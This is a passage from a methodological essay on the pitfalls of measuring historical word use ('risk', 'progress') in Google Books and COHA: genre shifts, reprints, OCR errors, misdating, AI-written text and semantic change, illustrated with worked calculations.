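The null model is much weaker evidence, although the reply describes it as a control for changes in the mix. Bollen and colleagues matched the random phrases to theirs in length and required them to appear in at least 100 of the 125 years, but did not match them on how common they are in fiction. A random set will include many phrases from reports and textbooks. Those phrases become rarer as fiction's share of the collection grows, so everyday phrases would rise above the baseline even if nobody's thinking had changed. A fairer baseline would use phrases that are also 43 per cent more common in fiction but have nothing to do with depression, such as descriptions of hair.

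A study that appeared about six weeks after the reply, and which Scheffer and Bollen also worked on, offers a check on the figure of 16 per cent. *The rise and fall of rationality in language* (Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues, 2021) estimates that fiction rose from about 5 per cent of Google's corpus up to 1975 to about 35 per cent in recent years. With that increase, phrases that are 43 per cent more common in fiction than overall would become 14 to 25 per cent more common, depending on whether the 43 per cent applies to the start or the end of the period. The reply's figure is therefore reasonable. Comparing it with the surge itself is harder, because the main charts show standard deviations from each phrase's long-run average instead of percentages.

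Scheffer and colleagues also acknowledge that general English without the fiction collection "cannot be considered free of fiction", because some novels lack the label. The surge they found in words about intuition and emotion is also larger in the full corpus than in non-fiction, probably because fiction's share grew. Both points support the critics, but the trend ran in the same direction in fiction, in non-fiction, in the 2009 edition and in The New York Times. Those results concern a different list of words, but they make it less likely that recent shifts towards personal language come only from Google's choice of books.

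On balance, the reply rebuts the claim that books Google labels as fiction produced the surge by themselves. The surge could still have come from novels without that label, or from memoirs and self-help books, which also use "I am a" often. Removing fiction also does not correct for the change in who supplied the books, from librarians to publishers, which could have altered the mix of non-fiction as well.

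### Reprints

The change of source had worried Schmidt for years. Schmidt (2014) found in *Biblio bizarre* that one company, BiblioBazaar, seemed to account for almost 45 per cent of the 2008 books in the 2009 edition. The company sold reprints of out-of-copyright books, printed on demand. When Publishers Weekly asked the company's president whether it had published 270,000 books in 2009, he said it had, if publishing meant preparing the files and catalogue data needed to print and sell them.

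Schmidt could not count BiblioBazaar's titles directly, so he measured the proportion of books that mention the company's name. He reasoned that other publishers' books would hardly ever mention a firm that barely existed before that year. The vocabulary supports him, since "thou", "thee" and "thy" became about five times as common in 2007 and 2008 after centuries of decline. According to Broadstreet, Schmidt found another spike in these words around 2016 in the newer data.

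Earlier breaks in the collection had much smaller effects. When Harvard's books dropped out after 1922, most medical terms became less common, but only by a few percentage points. Schmidt advised distrusting anyone who uses Google's post-2000 data as evidence. When he wrote, the Ngram Viewer's charts stopped at 2000 by default, and Michel and colleagues had also urged readers not to rely on later years.

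Reprints make a recent year resemble an older one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "risk" appears 200 times per million words in new books from 2008 and 50 times per million in reprints of Victorian books, which make up 45 per cent of the text. The overall frequency for the year would be 132.5 per million, a third lower than in the new books alone. Reprints therefore cannot explain a rise in "risk", and could hide part of one. If Victorian authors wrote more about progress than authors do now, reprints would also hide part of a decline in progress words.

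### What this means for "risk" and "progress"

Stopping at 2000 removes most of the reprints but keeps the decades when scientific writing seems to have been growing. Continuing to the present adds the growth of fiction. These two changes affect Burn-Murdoch's two findings, a fall of about 25 per cent in progress words and a severalfold rise in risk words, very differently. The table shows how much usage would have to differ between kinds of book for the changing mix alone to produce each trend, using a fourfold rise in risk words as the example.

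| Change in the mix | To produce a fourfold rise | To produce a 25 per cent fall |
|---|---|---|
| Science grows from 10% to 50% (invented) | Science uses the words 31 times as often as other books | Science uses them about two-fifths as often as other books |
| Fiction grows from 5% to 35% (Scheffer and colleagues) | Fiction uses the words 21 times as often as other books | Fiction uses them one-fifth as often as other books |

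The growth of fiction is a poor explanation for the rise in risk words. Novelists may write more about worry than engineers do, but hardly 21 times as much about threats, risks and worries combined. More fiction would probably make a technical word such as "risk" less frequent.

Growth in fiction could much more easily explain the fall in progress words. Novelists would only need to use words like "improvement" one-fifth as often as other authors, which is quite plausible. Scheffer and colleagues list "development" and "technical" among the words that rose most clearly before 1980 and declined most clearly afterwards, as one would expect from the growth of fiction. Fiction's share stayed at about 5 per cent until 1975, so any decline in progress words before then must have another cause. A decline that began only when fiction started to grow would be weak evidence that authors had lost interest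 in progress.

### Checks a reader can run

The quickest check uses Google's fiction collection. The Ngram Viewer can divide a word's frequency in one collection by its frequency in another, and Google's own example does this for "wizard". The equivalent for risk is:

(risk:eng_2012 / risk:eng_fiction_2012)

The codes select the 2012 edition because Pechenick and colleagues examined and trusted its fiction collection. Later fiction collections include books that a library or publisher identified as fiction, and would need to be examined separately. If the ratio stays flat while "risk" rises, the word has spread through novels as fast as through everything else, and the growth of science cannot be the main cause. If the ratio climbs, the increase is concentrated outside fiction, which could mean that there are more scientific books or that non-fiction writers have begun to use the word more.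 Charting "risk" in fiction alone is also useful, since textbooks can have little effect there, although changing fashions in fiction, such as a boom in thrillers, might raise "risk" and "danger" together.

A second check uses marker words, whose frequency depends heavily on the kind of book and has no obvious link with attitudes to risk. "Figure" and "et al" indicate academic writing, "hair" and "toes" indicate fiction, and "thee" indicates reprints. A reader can chart these words beside "risk" and look for turning points that coincide. A shared rise over fifty years is very weak evidence, because thousands of words rise over such a period. But if "risk" starts rising faster when "Figure" does and levels off when "hair" starts to climb, a change in the mix of books becomes a plausible explanation. Marker words can also become more or less common for other reasons. "Et al" would become more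 common if scientists worked in larger teams, even if they published no more books.

Subject classes allow a more direct test, but they require a catalogue. *Giving Shape to Large Digital Libraries through Exploratory Data Analysis* (Organisciak, Schmidt and Downie, 2021) describes how HathiTrust+Bookworm can split its word charts by Library of Congress subject class, country of publication and intended audience. One demonstration compares the use of words in books classed as science with their general use. The tool also covers books still in copyright, about two-thirds of the collection, because it displays counts and not text.

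*Using the Hathi Trust Bookworm Tool* uses the word "democracy" as an example and finds that a surprising number of books on education mention it, especially around the Second World War. The example counts the texts that contain the word, and that count grows whenever libraries add books, so words per million is the better setting for "risk". The HathiTrust Research Center's *HathiTrust+Bookworm* accepts only single words, so it can chart "risk" in medicine and in history but not "acceptable risk".

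A reader who has a rate for each class can hold the mix constant by weighting the later year's rates by the earlier year's shares. In an invented example, the rate for "risk" rises between 1965 and 2005 from 200 to 300 per million in science and from 30 to 60 in other books, while science grows from 10 to 50 per cent of the collection.

| | Calculation | "Risk" per million words |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 30 | 47 |
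| 2005, actual mix | 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 60 | 180 |
| 2005, with the mix of 1965 | 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 60 | 84 |

Use of the word increases almost fourfold in the raw figures. With the mix of science and fiction held constant, it increases by a factor of 1.8, and the growing share of science accounts for the rest. The word became more common in both kinds of writing.

HathiTrust data need this adjustment as much as Google's do. Schmidt (2022) shows that HathiTrust's contributing libraries and subjects change over time. Building a consistent sample across the 1920s copyright line takes some work. After about 1960, the classes for Asian history and Asian literature are each larger than their American counterparts, so a reader should restrict the search to books in English before comparing classes.

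Some researchers report the mix of subjects in their corpus but use a weak test of whether it changed. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) charts the shares of ten subject categories in a corpus of Japanese books, which most users of Google's data cannot do. It then ranks the categories by size in each year and compares each ranking with the next year's. The average correlation is 0.966, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the paper concludes that changes in genre are unlikely to explain its results. But a slow drift can also produce a high correlation. If science grew by one percentage point a year for forty years, from 10 to 50 per cent, it would overtake another category only occasionally, and the ranking would look almost the same from one year to the next. Comparing the shares in the first and last decades would reveal the change.

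## Checking the scans, the dates and the edition of the data

Adjusting for the mix of books doesn't help if software misread the words in them or a catalogue put them in the wrong decade. These errors don't average out, even over millions of books. Software misreads older print more often, so a word can seem to become more common just because print improved.

### The long s

Until about 1800, English printers used a second form of the lowercase s, the long s (ſ), at the start and in the middle of words. It looks almost exactly like an f. Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns page images into text, has often misread "same" as "fame" and, as Younes and Reips mention, confused "sail" with "fail". Google notes that "best" often appears as "beft" in its 2009 data. When the error produces another real word, it lowers the count for the correct word and raises the count for the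 wrong one.

"Danger", "fear", "hazard" and "peril" contain no s, so the long s does not affect them. It does affect "risk", because printers used a short s before k until about 1750 and a long one for the rest of the century (Boston 1775, *The Long List of Rules for the Long S*, 2013). A search of Google's books for both spellings of "ask" by BabelStone (2006), a website on scripts and typography, found the long s in none of 54 matches from the first decade of the eighteenth century and in 94 per cent of matches from the 1770s. The long s then went out of fashion within a few years, and its share of matches for "those" fell from 96 per cent in 1790 to 12 per cent in 1810.

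Suppose that authors used "risk" 20 times per million words throughout, that printers treated it like "ask", and that the software misread half of all long s's.

| Period | Matches with a long s | "Risk" per million words, as measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1700s | 0% | 20.0 |
| 1740s | 57% | 14.3 |
| 1770s | 94% | 10.6 |
| 1810 (based on "those") | 12% | 18.8 |

"Risk" would seem to become almost 80 per cent more common between the 1770s and 1810, purely because printers changed their typefaces. Printers also set "progress" as "progreſs", which can be misread as "progrefs", so a sharp rise in the word around 1800 could look like a cultural change at the height of the industrial revolution. "Improvement" has no s, so researchers can check whether it rises at the same time. They can also add the misreadings back in with Ngram Viewer searches such as (risk + rifk) and (progress + progrefs).

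### Error rates by period

Worn type, faint ink and damaged paper cause errors even in texts printed after the long s disappeared. In a 2009 article for D-Lib Magazine, Tanner, Muñoz and Ros gave rough figures for the share of characters that OCR gets right. The share rarely exceeds 85 per cent for print from before 1900 and usually exceeds 95 per cent for print from 1900 to 1950. Only for print from after 1950 is 99.98 per cent usually achievable. The table shows how those rates would affect the measured frequency of two words that authors always used 100 times per million, if errors affected each letter independently.

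| Date of print | Characters correct | "Risk", as measured | "Improvement", as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1900 | 85% | 52 | 17 |
| 1900 to 1950 | 95% | 81 | 57 |
| After 1950 | 99.98% | 99.9 | 99.8 |

The first figure for "risk" is 0.85 to the fourth power, because the software has to get four letters right. "Improvement" has eleven letters, so its false rise is much larger. Real errors cluster on bad pages, and OCR programs check their output against a dictionary, so the actual distortion should be smaller.

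Measured OCR accuracy is still poor for old print. Tanner and colleagues had typists copy passages from about 1 per cent of the British Library's two million digitized pages of nineteenth-century newspapers, then compared the copies with the OCR text. The software got 78 per cent of words right, but only 68.4 per cent of the content words that people search for. The researchers chose some of the clearest passages on each page, so accuracy across whole pages is probably lower.

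The usual test case for eighteenth-century books is Eighteenth Century Collections Online (ECCO), a commercial archive that typists have partly transcribed by hand. Hill and Hengchen (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of dirty OCR on historical text analysis*, found that about 74 per cent of the words in the OCR text were correct on average, and that it captured about 81 per cent of the words in the hand-typed version. Linguistic DNA's *Experimenting with the imperfect* (2016) compared the two versions of 2,169 texts. The OCR contained only 71 per cent of the words beginning with "transl-", with rates ranging from 52 per cent for "Translator" to 91 per cent for "translator's". A single correction factor for the whole century would therefore be wrong for most words.

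Much lower error rates sometimes come from a less demanding test. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, reports that scanning corrupted 1.57 per cent of words. Its compilers searched for visible damage, such as a digit or stray symbol inside a word, a capital letter after a lowercase one, or a long word with no vowels. They then subtracted the rate of false alarms in clean transcriptions. A test like this would miss "same" misread as "fame" and "risk" misread as "rifk".

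OCR quality scores are also hard to interpret. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) analysed about a million Harvard volumes from Google's scanning project. Google's score and a second program's score both averaged 88, but they differed by about 10 points for books from the eighteenth and twentieth centuries, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

A researcher who needs an early series can check a sample of pages from each decade by hand. If R is the share of genuine occurrences that the software found, and P is the share of its hits that are genuine, then

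corrected frequency = measured frequency × P ÷ R

If the measured frequency is 10 per million, P is 95 per cent and R is 71 per cent, the corrected frequency is about 13.4 per million. The sample should cover the word being studied, because "danger" and "risk" can have very different error rates in the same book.

### Which claims depend on the scans

OCR errors explain almost none of the rise in "risk" since 1960. To produce a fourfold rise, the software would have had to miss three-quarters of the word's occurrences in books from the 1960s. At the accuracy Tanner and colleagues give for modern print, it would miss fewer than one in a thousand. OCR errors also don't explain the two-century decline in "danger" and "fear" that Li and colleagues found, because better print should have made both words seem more common over time.

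Claims about the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries are much more vulnerable to scanning errors. Burn-Murdoch's comparison of British and Spanish books depends on when each country's vocabulary of progress began to grow, and the two countries' printers followed different rules for the long s. The small number of early books already weakens the comparison, which needs a check of the spelling in both languages before anyone accepts it.

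OCR errors matter less when a researcher compares texts of similar age and quality. infoDOCKET's *The Impact of OCR Quality on the Use of Digitized Historical Newspapers* (2014) describes a study that compared the words newspapers used in two phases of a trial. The researchers ran the test on raw OCR and again after correcting the text to 98 per cent accuracy, and concluded that correction was "desirable but not essential". Both phases presumably had similar errors, which is a reasonable assumption for a single trial but not for a series that runs from 1750 to 1950.

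### Better transcription with language models

Language models can now repair some of this damage. Bourne's *Reading the unreadable* (2024) used Pixtral 12B, which takes images as input, to transcribe about 84,000 pages from six nineteenth-century British periodicals whose original OCR had largely failed. In tests against human transcriptions, the model's median character error rate was 1 per cent, a fifth of the next best system's. By the calculation used above, that would raise the chance of getting all four letters of "risk" right from about 81 to 96 per cent.

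Correcting old OCR text without rechecking the images works less well. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) reports that one family of language models reduced errors in historical texts by 28 to 40 per cent. If this applied equally to words, the share of wrong words in the British Library's newspapers would fall from 22 per cent to between 13 and 16 per cent. Bourne mentions reductions of more than 50 per cent elsewhere, but earlier attempts on the same periodicals only partly succeeded. A model with only the text must guess from context whether "fame" was originally "same", and it cannot recover a line that the original OCR program skipped.

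Some newspaper collections remain very noisy. In *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs*, Dobranić, Munda and colleagues (2026) sorted the paragraphs of two Slovene dailies by topic and had to discard 85 per cent of them in one paper and 88 per cent in the other. The discarded paragraphs include fragments and text that fitted no topic as well as garbled scans, so these percentages are not error rates. But if the discarded share changes from decade to decade, the kind of newspaper writing that remains changes too.

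Newer models also make errors that are harder to notice. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) tested a dedicated OCR model and Qwen, a general model for images and text, on about 10,000 lines of historical English print, mostly from the eighteenth century. They had trained both to preserve the original spelling. Qwen got fewer characters wrong, 0.60 per cent against the OCR model's 1.05 per cent, but it sometimes modernized words, changing "Antient" to "Ancient" and "imploy" to "employ". It also changed "rigorously enforced" to "merely enforced", which reverses the sense and would get past any spellchecker.

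New transcriptions made by a model could make a risk series more or less accurate. Many eighteenth-century authors wrote "risque". If the model changed every "risque" to "risk", the count would arguably improve, because it would include both spellings. If it did so only on faint pages, the series would partly reflect the condition of the paper. A model that fills gaps with plausible words may also choose words common today, which would make the past look more like the present. Researchers should therefore compare a sample of the new transcriptions with the page images, even when the average error rate is very low.

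### Wrong dates and old books

Accurate text can still be assigned to the wrong year. Nextgov's *Bigger, better Google Ngrams* (2012) reports that searches for "Microsoft" and "Google" in the first edition of Google's data produced bumps around 1900. Better dating removed them from the 2012 edition.

Such errors can come from library records. Cargnelutti and colleagues could not assign a valid date to 32 per cent of the Harvard records. Some dates had missing digits, such as "18uu". Others were for periodicals, where the catalogue usually gives the years the whole publication ran. A program that takes the first year in such a record could date a 1990 issue of a magazine to 1899.

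Misdated books have little effect on the measured frequency of common words, but they can make new words seem older than they are. Suppose that 2 per cent of the text labelled 1900 really comes from the 1990s, and that "risk" occurs 50 times per million words in genuine text from 1900 and 200 times in the later text. The measured figure for 1900 would be 53, which is close to the true one. But if "risk assessment" occurred 10 times per million in the 1990s and never in 1900, it would appear in 1900 at 0.2 per million, and anyone looking for the phrase's origin would date it decades too early. Researchers can correct this by opening the earliest books in Google Books and reading their title pages.

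A reprint can be correctly dated even though its wording is older. According to BabelStone, the fifth edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, published in 1817, used the long s throughout because it was a lightly corrected reprint of an 1810 edition. The gap can be much longer, as with the website owner's 1785 copy of a popular guide to English first published in 1709 or earlier.

Tolonen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2021) found a substantial number of reprints and new editions in ECCO. At Harvard, Cargnelutti and colleagues identified 41,366 volumes, or 3.84 per cent of the collection, that nearly duplicate another volume. This count understates the number of reprints because their method matches almost identical text and a library may own only a later edition of a work.

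Mazières and Poibeau deal with reprints by linking every edition to the year the work first appeared, although they have a precise first date for only 61 per cent of works. The date of first publication is better for studying what authors thought, but the reprint date may be more useful for studying what people read, because a publisher who reissues a book expects people to buy it.

### When a new edition changes the chart

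A chart of word use can change between editions of the data, even if nobody has written or printed anything new. Pechenick and colleagues show that "Figure" with a capital letter overtakes "figure" in the 1970s in the 2009 edition of Google's English fiction, but not in the stricter 2012 edition. A researcher using only the first edition could have concluded that novelists had become more technical.

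Google's later editions also use better OCR and different rules for phrases. The 2009 edition counted phrases that crossed the end of a sentence but not those that crossed a page break, and the 2012 and 2019 editions do the reverse. The frequency of "worth the risk" could therefore change slightly even if the books stayed the same. Commercial archives change too. *Quantifying the Impact of the ECCO Remediation Project* (Houghton, 2023) reports that the publisher Gale replaced the OCR text in both ECCO and the Times Digital Archive in May 2023. The error rates above and many published studies describe ECCO's older text.

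When Google released its second edition, Language Log's *A new chapter for Google Ngrams* (2012) welcomed the decision to keep the old data searchable, which lets others repeat earlier studies. The same feature allows a quick test of any risk trend:

risk:eng_2009, risk:eng_2012, risk:eng_2019, risk:eng

If the four lines agree over the years they share, the trend does not depend on the edition. The last code refers to the current data, which keep changing, so a researcher who uses it should save the numbers and note the date.

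### AI-written text after 2022

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a growing amount of published text has been partly written by language models. This affects word counts because models use some words more or less often than people do. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) compared how often people and models use words of obligation. In one test they gave GPT-4o and Claude the same 150 story prompts that human authors had answered on Reddit. In another they analysed 19 million words of replies from eleven models, mostly to requests for personal advice. In every comparison, the models used a group of words including "must", "should", "have to" and "had to" less often than people did.

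The difference depends on the word and the kind of writing. Models used "need to" at least as often as people in instructions and answers to questions, but not in persuasive student essays. Hart and colleagues compared their results with Google Books data from 1920 to 2022. The models' rates were within or below the range for books, while the rates for people writing informally online were often above it. AI text could therefore sharply lower the frequency of "should" in a collection of forum posts but hardly change it in one of formal books.

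Other habits of AI text could more directly affect counts of words about risk and progress. Hart and colleagues describe a study by Yao and Liu (2025) in which ChatGPT wrote academic book reviews with fewer hedges than human reviewers used. This alone could lower a count of cautious words that included "might" or "perhaps". They also cite Reinhart and colleagues (2025), who found that models use more nouns formed from verbs and adjectives, such as "improvement". AI text might therefore raise a count of progress words without any new optimism. None of these studies measured use of the word "risk" itself.

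A small difference would be enough to distort a short series. If AI text makes up a share a of the collection and uses "risk" k times as often as human text, the overall frequency changes by a factor of

1 + a × (k − 1)

If AI wrote a third of the text and used the word 1.3 times as often as people do, the word's frequency would rise by 10 per cent. That is trivial beside a fourfold rise since the 1950s, but it could easily be mistaken for a new trend between 2022 and 2026. An update to one popular model could also change the wording of thousands of books at once. Upton Sinclair's novels had a similar effect when they made "Lanny" common, but on a far smaller scale.

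Removing AI-written books would not fully restore the old series. Hart and colleagues cite Yakura and colleagues (2024), who found that words ChatGPT favours have become more common in human speech since its release. People may be picking up its vocabulary without any change in what they believe.

The safest course is to end the main series in 2022, the last year in the dataset Google added in 2024, and to plot later years separately. Anyone who extends the series should first estimate k by giving several current models the same tasks as human authors in each genre and counting "risk" in both sets of texts. The AI share a is harder to establish, so the extended series should show results for a range of plausible values of a. If a small change in that share reverses the direction of the line after 2022, the data cannot show whether people have begun to write more or less about risk.

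## Checking what the words mean: how "risk" became a medical and technical term

An accurate scan with the right date can still mislead, because a word may not have meant in 1820 what it means today. Linguists call this semantic change, a change over time in what a word means or in the contexts where people use it. Li and colleagues give the example of "broadcast", which 150 years ago referred to spreading seed and now refers to spreading information. A chart that used the word's frequency to measure interest in the media would include early uses about sowing seed.

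"Risk" has changed less completely than "broadcast", but it has moved a long way from the merchants and sailors who first used it.

### The rise in "risk" and the company it keeps

Li and colleagues used three collections, the largest of which was the 2012 edition of Google's English books. They checked some results in the genre-balanced COHA, which then had about 400 million words, and others in all 1.8 million articles The New York Times published from 1987 to 2007. They hoped for convergent validity, meaning agreement between independent measures of the same thing.

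In Google's English books, the increase is steepest from about 1970. Li and colleagues found similar increases in French, German, Italian and Spanish, so a passing fashion in English is an unlikely explanation. The word is much rarer in German than in the other four languages. The increases could still reflect a growing share of scientific writing, because all five collections come from Google and scientists in all five languages took up the same statistical methods. The similar rise in COHA is a better check on that possibility.

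"Danger" and "fear" became rarer over the same period, and Li and colleagues saw no sign that public writing had become more negative in general. But the words around "risk" did become more negative. In earlier research, about 30 people had rated each of 13,915 English words for pleasantness. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings of the words that appeared near "risk" each year, giving more weight to the more frequent ones. In the early nineteenth century, the words near "risk" were more pleasant on average than those near "danger", "fear", "hazard" or "death". By the end of the twentieth, they were less pleasant than those near "danger", "hazard" or even "death".

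The method scores how pleasant a sentence's subject matter is, not what the author thinks about it, so this result is weaker evidence of growing dread than it sounds. "Lowers the risk of cancer" is good news but scores badly because cancer is unpleasant, while "the risk brought handsome profits" scores well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the sentiment of the context, not of the word itself.

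The words around "risk" became more negative just as "risk" became more closely associated with measurement and prevention, which puzzled researchers. Medical writing could explain both trends, since an article about preventing heart attacks has to mention heart attacks.

### Measuring a change in meaning

Li and colleagues measured how much the meaning of "risk" had changed using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe the contexts in which each word appears. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists, so "danger" should be closer to "peril" than to "butter".

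The embeddings for Google's books start from a count of how often any two of 50,000 common words occur within the same stretch of five words. The next step compares each count with what chance would produce. For words x and y, the score is

max(0, log[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))])

where p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of the two words and p(x, y) is the probability of the pair. If "risk" had a probability of 1 in 10,000 and "disease" of 1 in 5,000, chance alone would pair them 1 time in 50 million. If the actual figure were 1 in 500,000, they would occur together 100 times as often as chance predicts, and the score would be the logarithm of 100. Pairs that occur together less often than chance predicts score zero. Each word now has 50,000 scores, one for every possible neighbour, and a compression method reduces them to 300 numbers.

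Researchers can then compare a word's list for 1820 with its list for 2000. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for lists a and b is

(a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Suppose that lists had only two numbers, one for trade and one for disease, and that "risk" went from (3, 1) to (1, 3). The similarity would be (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) ÷ (√10 × √10), or 0.6. A word whose contexts had not changed at all would score 1. These are the scores that Li and colleagues report:

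| Similarity between 1820 and 2000 | Google Books | COHA |
|---|---|---|
| "Risk" | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| "Danger" | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Fear" | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| "Hazard" | 0.56 | 0.54 |

"Risk" changed the most in both collections. Its lead over "danger" and "fear" is large, especially in COHA, but its lead over "hazard" there is only 0.12. Some of the measured change may be noise. A rare word provides few examples, so its list would differ somewhat between two samples even if its use had not changed. Li and colleagues had to begin the COHA comparison in 1820 because "risk" was too rare in the previous decade to give a stable result, and the corpus has only about 7 million words for the 1820s. A researcher could estimate the noise by splitting each period's text in half at random, building a list from each half and comparing the two.

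In COHA, the five words with lists most similar to that of "risk" in 1820 were "loss", "expense", "danger", "trouble" and "run", the last presumably from "run the risk". In 2000 they were "disease", "diabetes", "cancer", "rate" and "factors". In Google's books, "risk" moved towards "prevalence" and "prevention", while "danger" and "hazard" stayed near "harm", "threat" and "peril".

Outside books, people seem to understand the word differently. Li and colleagues cite a project that asked people for the first word that came to mind when they read "risk". The most popular answers included "danger", "game", "reward", "gamble", "chance" and "money", none of which is medical. Li and colleagues think that texts may be the better guide, because they record situations where someone found "risk" the right word, while quick associations depend partly on how common a word is or how it sounds. But the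 difference matters for claims about public attitudes, because a word can become medical in print while most people still connect it with gambling, including the chance of winning.

### From battlefields to clinics

To find the topics mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues took every five-word phrase in Google's English books that began or ended with "risk" and treated each year's phrases as one document. They then ran a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. The program doesn't label the groups, so the researchers read the most characteristic words in each one and chose a name.

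They found 15 topics, three of which concern war. One of these, with words such as "life", "imminent" and "battle", dominated the second half of the nineteenth century. Another peaked during the world wars, and the third during the Vietnam War. A nuclear topic peaked around 1985. Five health topics emerged from the 1970s, including one on obesity and diabetes that appeared after 2000. Two more topics cover HIV and AIDS. The remaining four cover the economy (two topics), the management of social risks, and risk analysis in general.

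Some of the topic labels fit their words only loosely. The characteristic words of the nuclear topic include "carcinogenic", "patient" and "infant", so it may be as much about medicine as about reactors or missiles. One of the economic topics features "assumption", "equilibrium" and "journal", which suggests economists writing for each other. The New York Times is a useful check because it is not a scientific publication, yet its articles produced the same broad categories. But that collection begins in 1987, well after the use of "risk" began to rise steeply, so it can confirm what the word was about by then but not how it came to be used that way.

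The shift from war to disease is also a shift in shares, because the model estimates what proportion of the words around "risk" belongs to each topic. War's share could therefore fall even if authors wrote about the risks of war as often as before. Suppose "risk" occurred 50 times per million words in 1950 and 200 times in 2000, and the share about war fell from 40 to 10 per cent. References to the risks of war would have stayed at 20 per million words.

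Li and colleagues found it reassuring that the topics track real threats, as infectious and violent deaths gave way to chronic disease. The change also limits what a count of "risk" can reveal about tolerance, because a total that combines two different uses of the word measures neither. A soldier who risks his life in battle, or a commander who risks an army, has decided to accept a danger. A "risk factor" for heart disease is a statistical property of a group of patients, who may never have heard of it.

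### What a balanced corpus can rule out

Li and colleagues argue that the growing amount of science in Google's collection could not explain the shift of "risk" toward medical use, because the word also became more common in COHA, which is balanced by genre.

COHA is also balanced within its broad genres. Davies (2012), in *Expanding horizons in historical linguistics*, reports that each decade's non-fiction is divided in nearly the same proportions among 24 categories based on the Library of Congress classification, such as history, religion and technology. Medical textbooks therefore cannot gradually come to dominate COHA's non-fiction, as they may have done in Google's books. The magazines come from at least ten titles per decade, and the kinds of magazine stay similar throughout the twentieth century.

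However, Davies balanced the corpus by kind of publication, not by topic. A general magazine can print more about cholesterol and pension funds each year without changing category. If health articles grew from 5 to 15 per cent of magazine text and used "risk" 400 times per million words, against 30 elsewhere, the rate for magazines would rise by about three-quarters with the balance of genres unchanged. Unlike a rise caused by a library buying more textbooks, this one would reflect a real change in what Americans read about. But it would be evidence of attention to health and money, not of willingness to accept a reactor or a new drug.

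A more technical problem is that COHA changed sources in 1990. According to *Composition of the Corpus of Historical American English*, its fiction, magazines, newspapers and non-fiction all draw on the Corpus of Contemporary American English from that year. That corpus contains academic journals but has no category for non-fiction books, so COHA's non-fiction may have changed from scanned books to journal articles, the problem Li and colleagues were trying to avoid. The effect on the whole corpus should be modest, since non-fiction makes up only about a tenth of the words. The steep rise in Google's books had also begun about two decades earlier. Charting "risk" separately in each genre would show whether its use in non-fiction jumps around 1990.

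On this evidence, the rise in the use of "risk" is real and not just a product of Google's choice of books. But COHA also strengthens the case that the word became medical. About half the words in COHA are fiction, yet three of the five nearest neighbours of "risk" in 2000 were "disease", "diabetes" and "cancer".

### The "risk epidemic" in medicine

The Norwegian psychologist John-Arne Skolbekken noticed the medical trend 25 years before Li and colleagues published their study. In the late 1980s, while recording accidents and near-accidents with hospital equipment, he began to suspect that much of what he thought he knew about risk was wrong. He searched MEDLINE, a database of medical research, for articles on the subject and saw that the number published rose every year.

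Skolbekken (1995), in *The Risk Epidemic in Medical Journals*, counted articles with "risk" or "risks" in the title or abstract between 1967 and 1991. He extended the count to 2006 in *Risikoepidemien* (Skolbekken, 2010).

| Years | Articles with "risk" | Share of all articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–71 | 990 | 0.1% |
| 1977–81 | 23,190 | 1.8% |
| 1987–91 | 81,586 | 4.5% |
| 1997–2001 | 154,702 | 6.3% |
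| 2002–06 | 243,387 | 7.8% |

The share grew about eightyfold from the first row to the last, but much of the early growth comes from a change in the database. MEDLINE did not register abstracts systematically before 1975, and in that year the number of articles with "risk" or one of the related words he searched for more than doubled. The comparison is safer from 1977 onwards, when the share still rose more than fourfold. Even that figure could be too high if more records gained abstracts after 1977 or if abstracts became longer, since either would give the word more chances to appear.

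The increase varied widely between journals. By 1987–91, about half the articles in two epidemiology journals mentioned risk. In 1991 the share was 10 to 12 per cent in most of the general medical journals, but only 6.5 per cent in The Lancet. In anaesthesia journals it climbed to nearly 6 per cent in the early 1980s and then stopped rising. A general decline in risk tolerance should have affected anaesthetists too, because their daily work involves a risk of patients dying.

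Skolbekken also tested whether "risk" had replaced its synonyms. If it had, the combined share of articles using any of these words should have stayed fairly constant. In the British Medical Journal, the share of articles mentioning hazards fell from 0.6 to 0.4 per cent between 1967–71 and 1987–91, while the share mentioning risk rose from 0.1 to 8.2 per cent. The combined share for "risk", "hazard", "danger" and "uncertainty" grew from about 0.9 to 8.9 per cent, ignoring articles that used more than one of them. Authors switching from "hazard" to "risk" can account for only a tiny part of the change.

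He didn't search for words such as "chance", "likelihood" or "incidence", whose use might have declined more. Doctors who once wrote that smokers got lung cancer more often could later report a "relative risk", the rate among smokers divided by the rate among non-smokers. In *Objectifying Uncertainty*, Schlich writes that the medical use of "risk" implies handling uncertainty by calculating probabilities. "Danger" has no such technical meaning. Although the statistical methods were much older, Skolbekken suggests that computers set off the rapid growth of the 1980s by letting many more researchers apply those methods to large amounts of data.

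Osteoporosis is an extreme case. Skolbekken's *Risikoepidemien* describes how a machine introduced in 1987 made bone mass quick and easy to measure. In 1994, World Health Organization experts defined osteoporosis as a bone mass 2.5 standard deviations below the norm for young people. The share of articles on osteoporosis that mentioned risk rose from 4 per cent in 1976–80 to 33 per cent in 1996–2000. The machine and the new definition led to thousands of articles, and this could have happened without anyone becoming more afraid of breaking a hip.

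Skolbekken argues that the numbers reflect a change in attitudes, from fatalism about illness to an ambition to control it. This comes close to a claim that tolerance of risk fell. But he places the change mainly among professionals, and cites research in South Wales that found fatalistic views of health were still common among ordinary people.

### "At risk" in The Times

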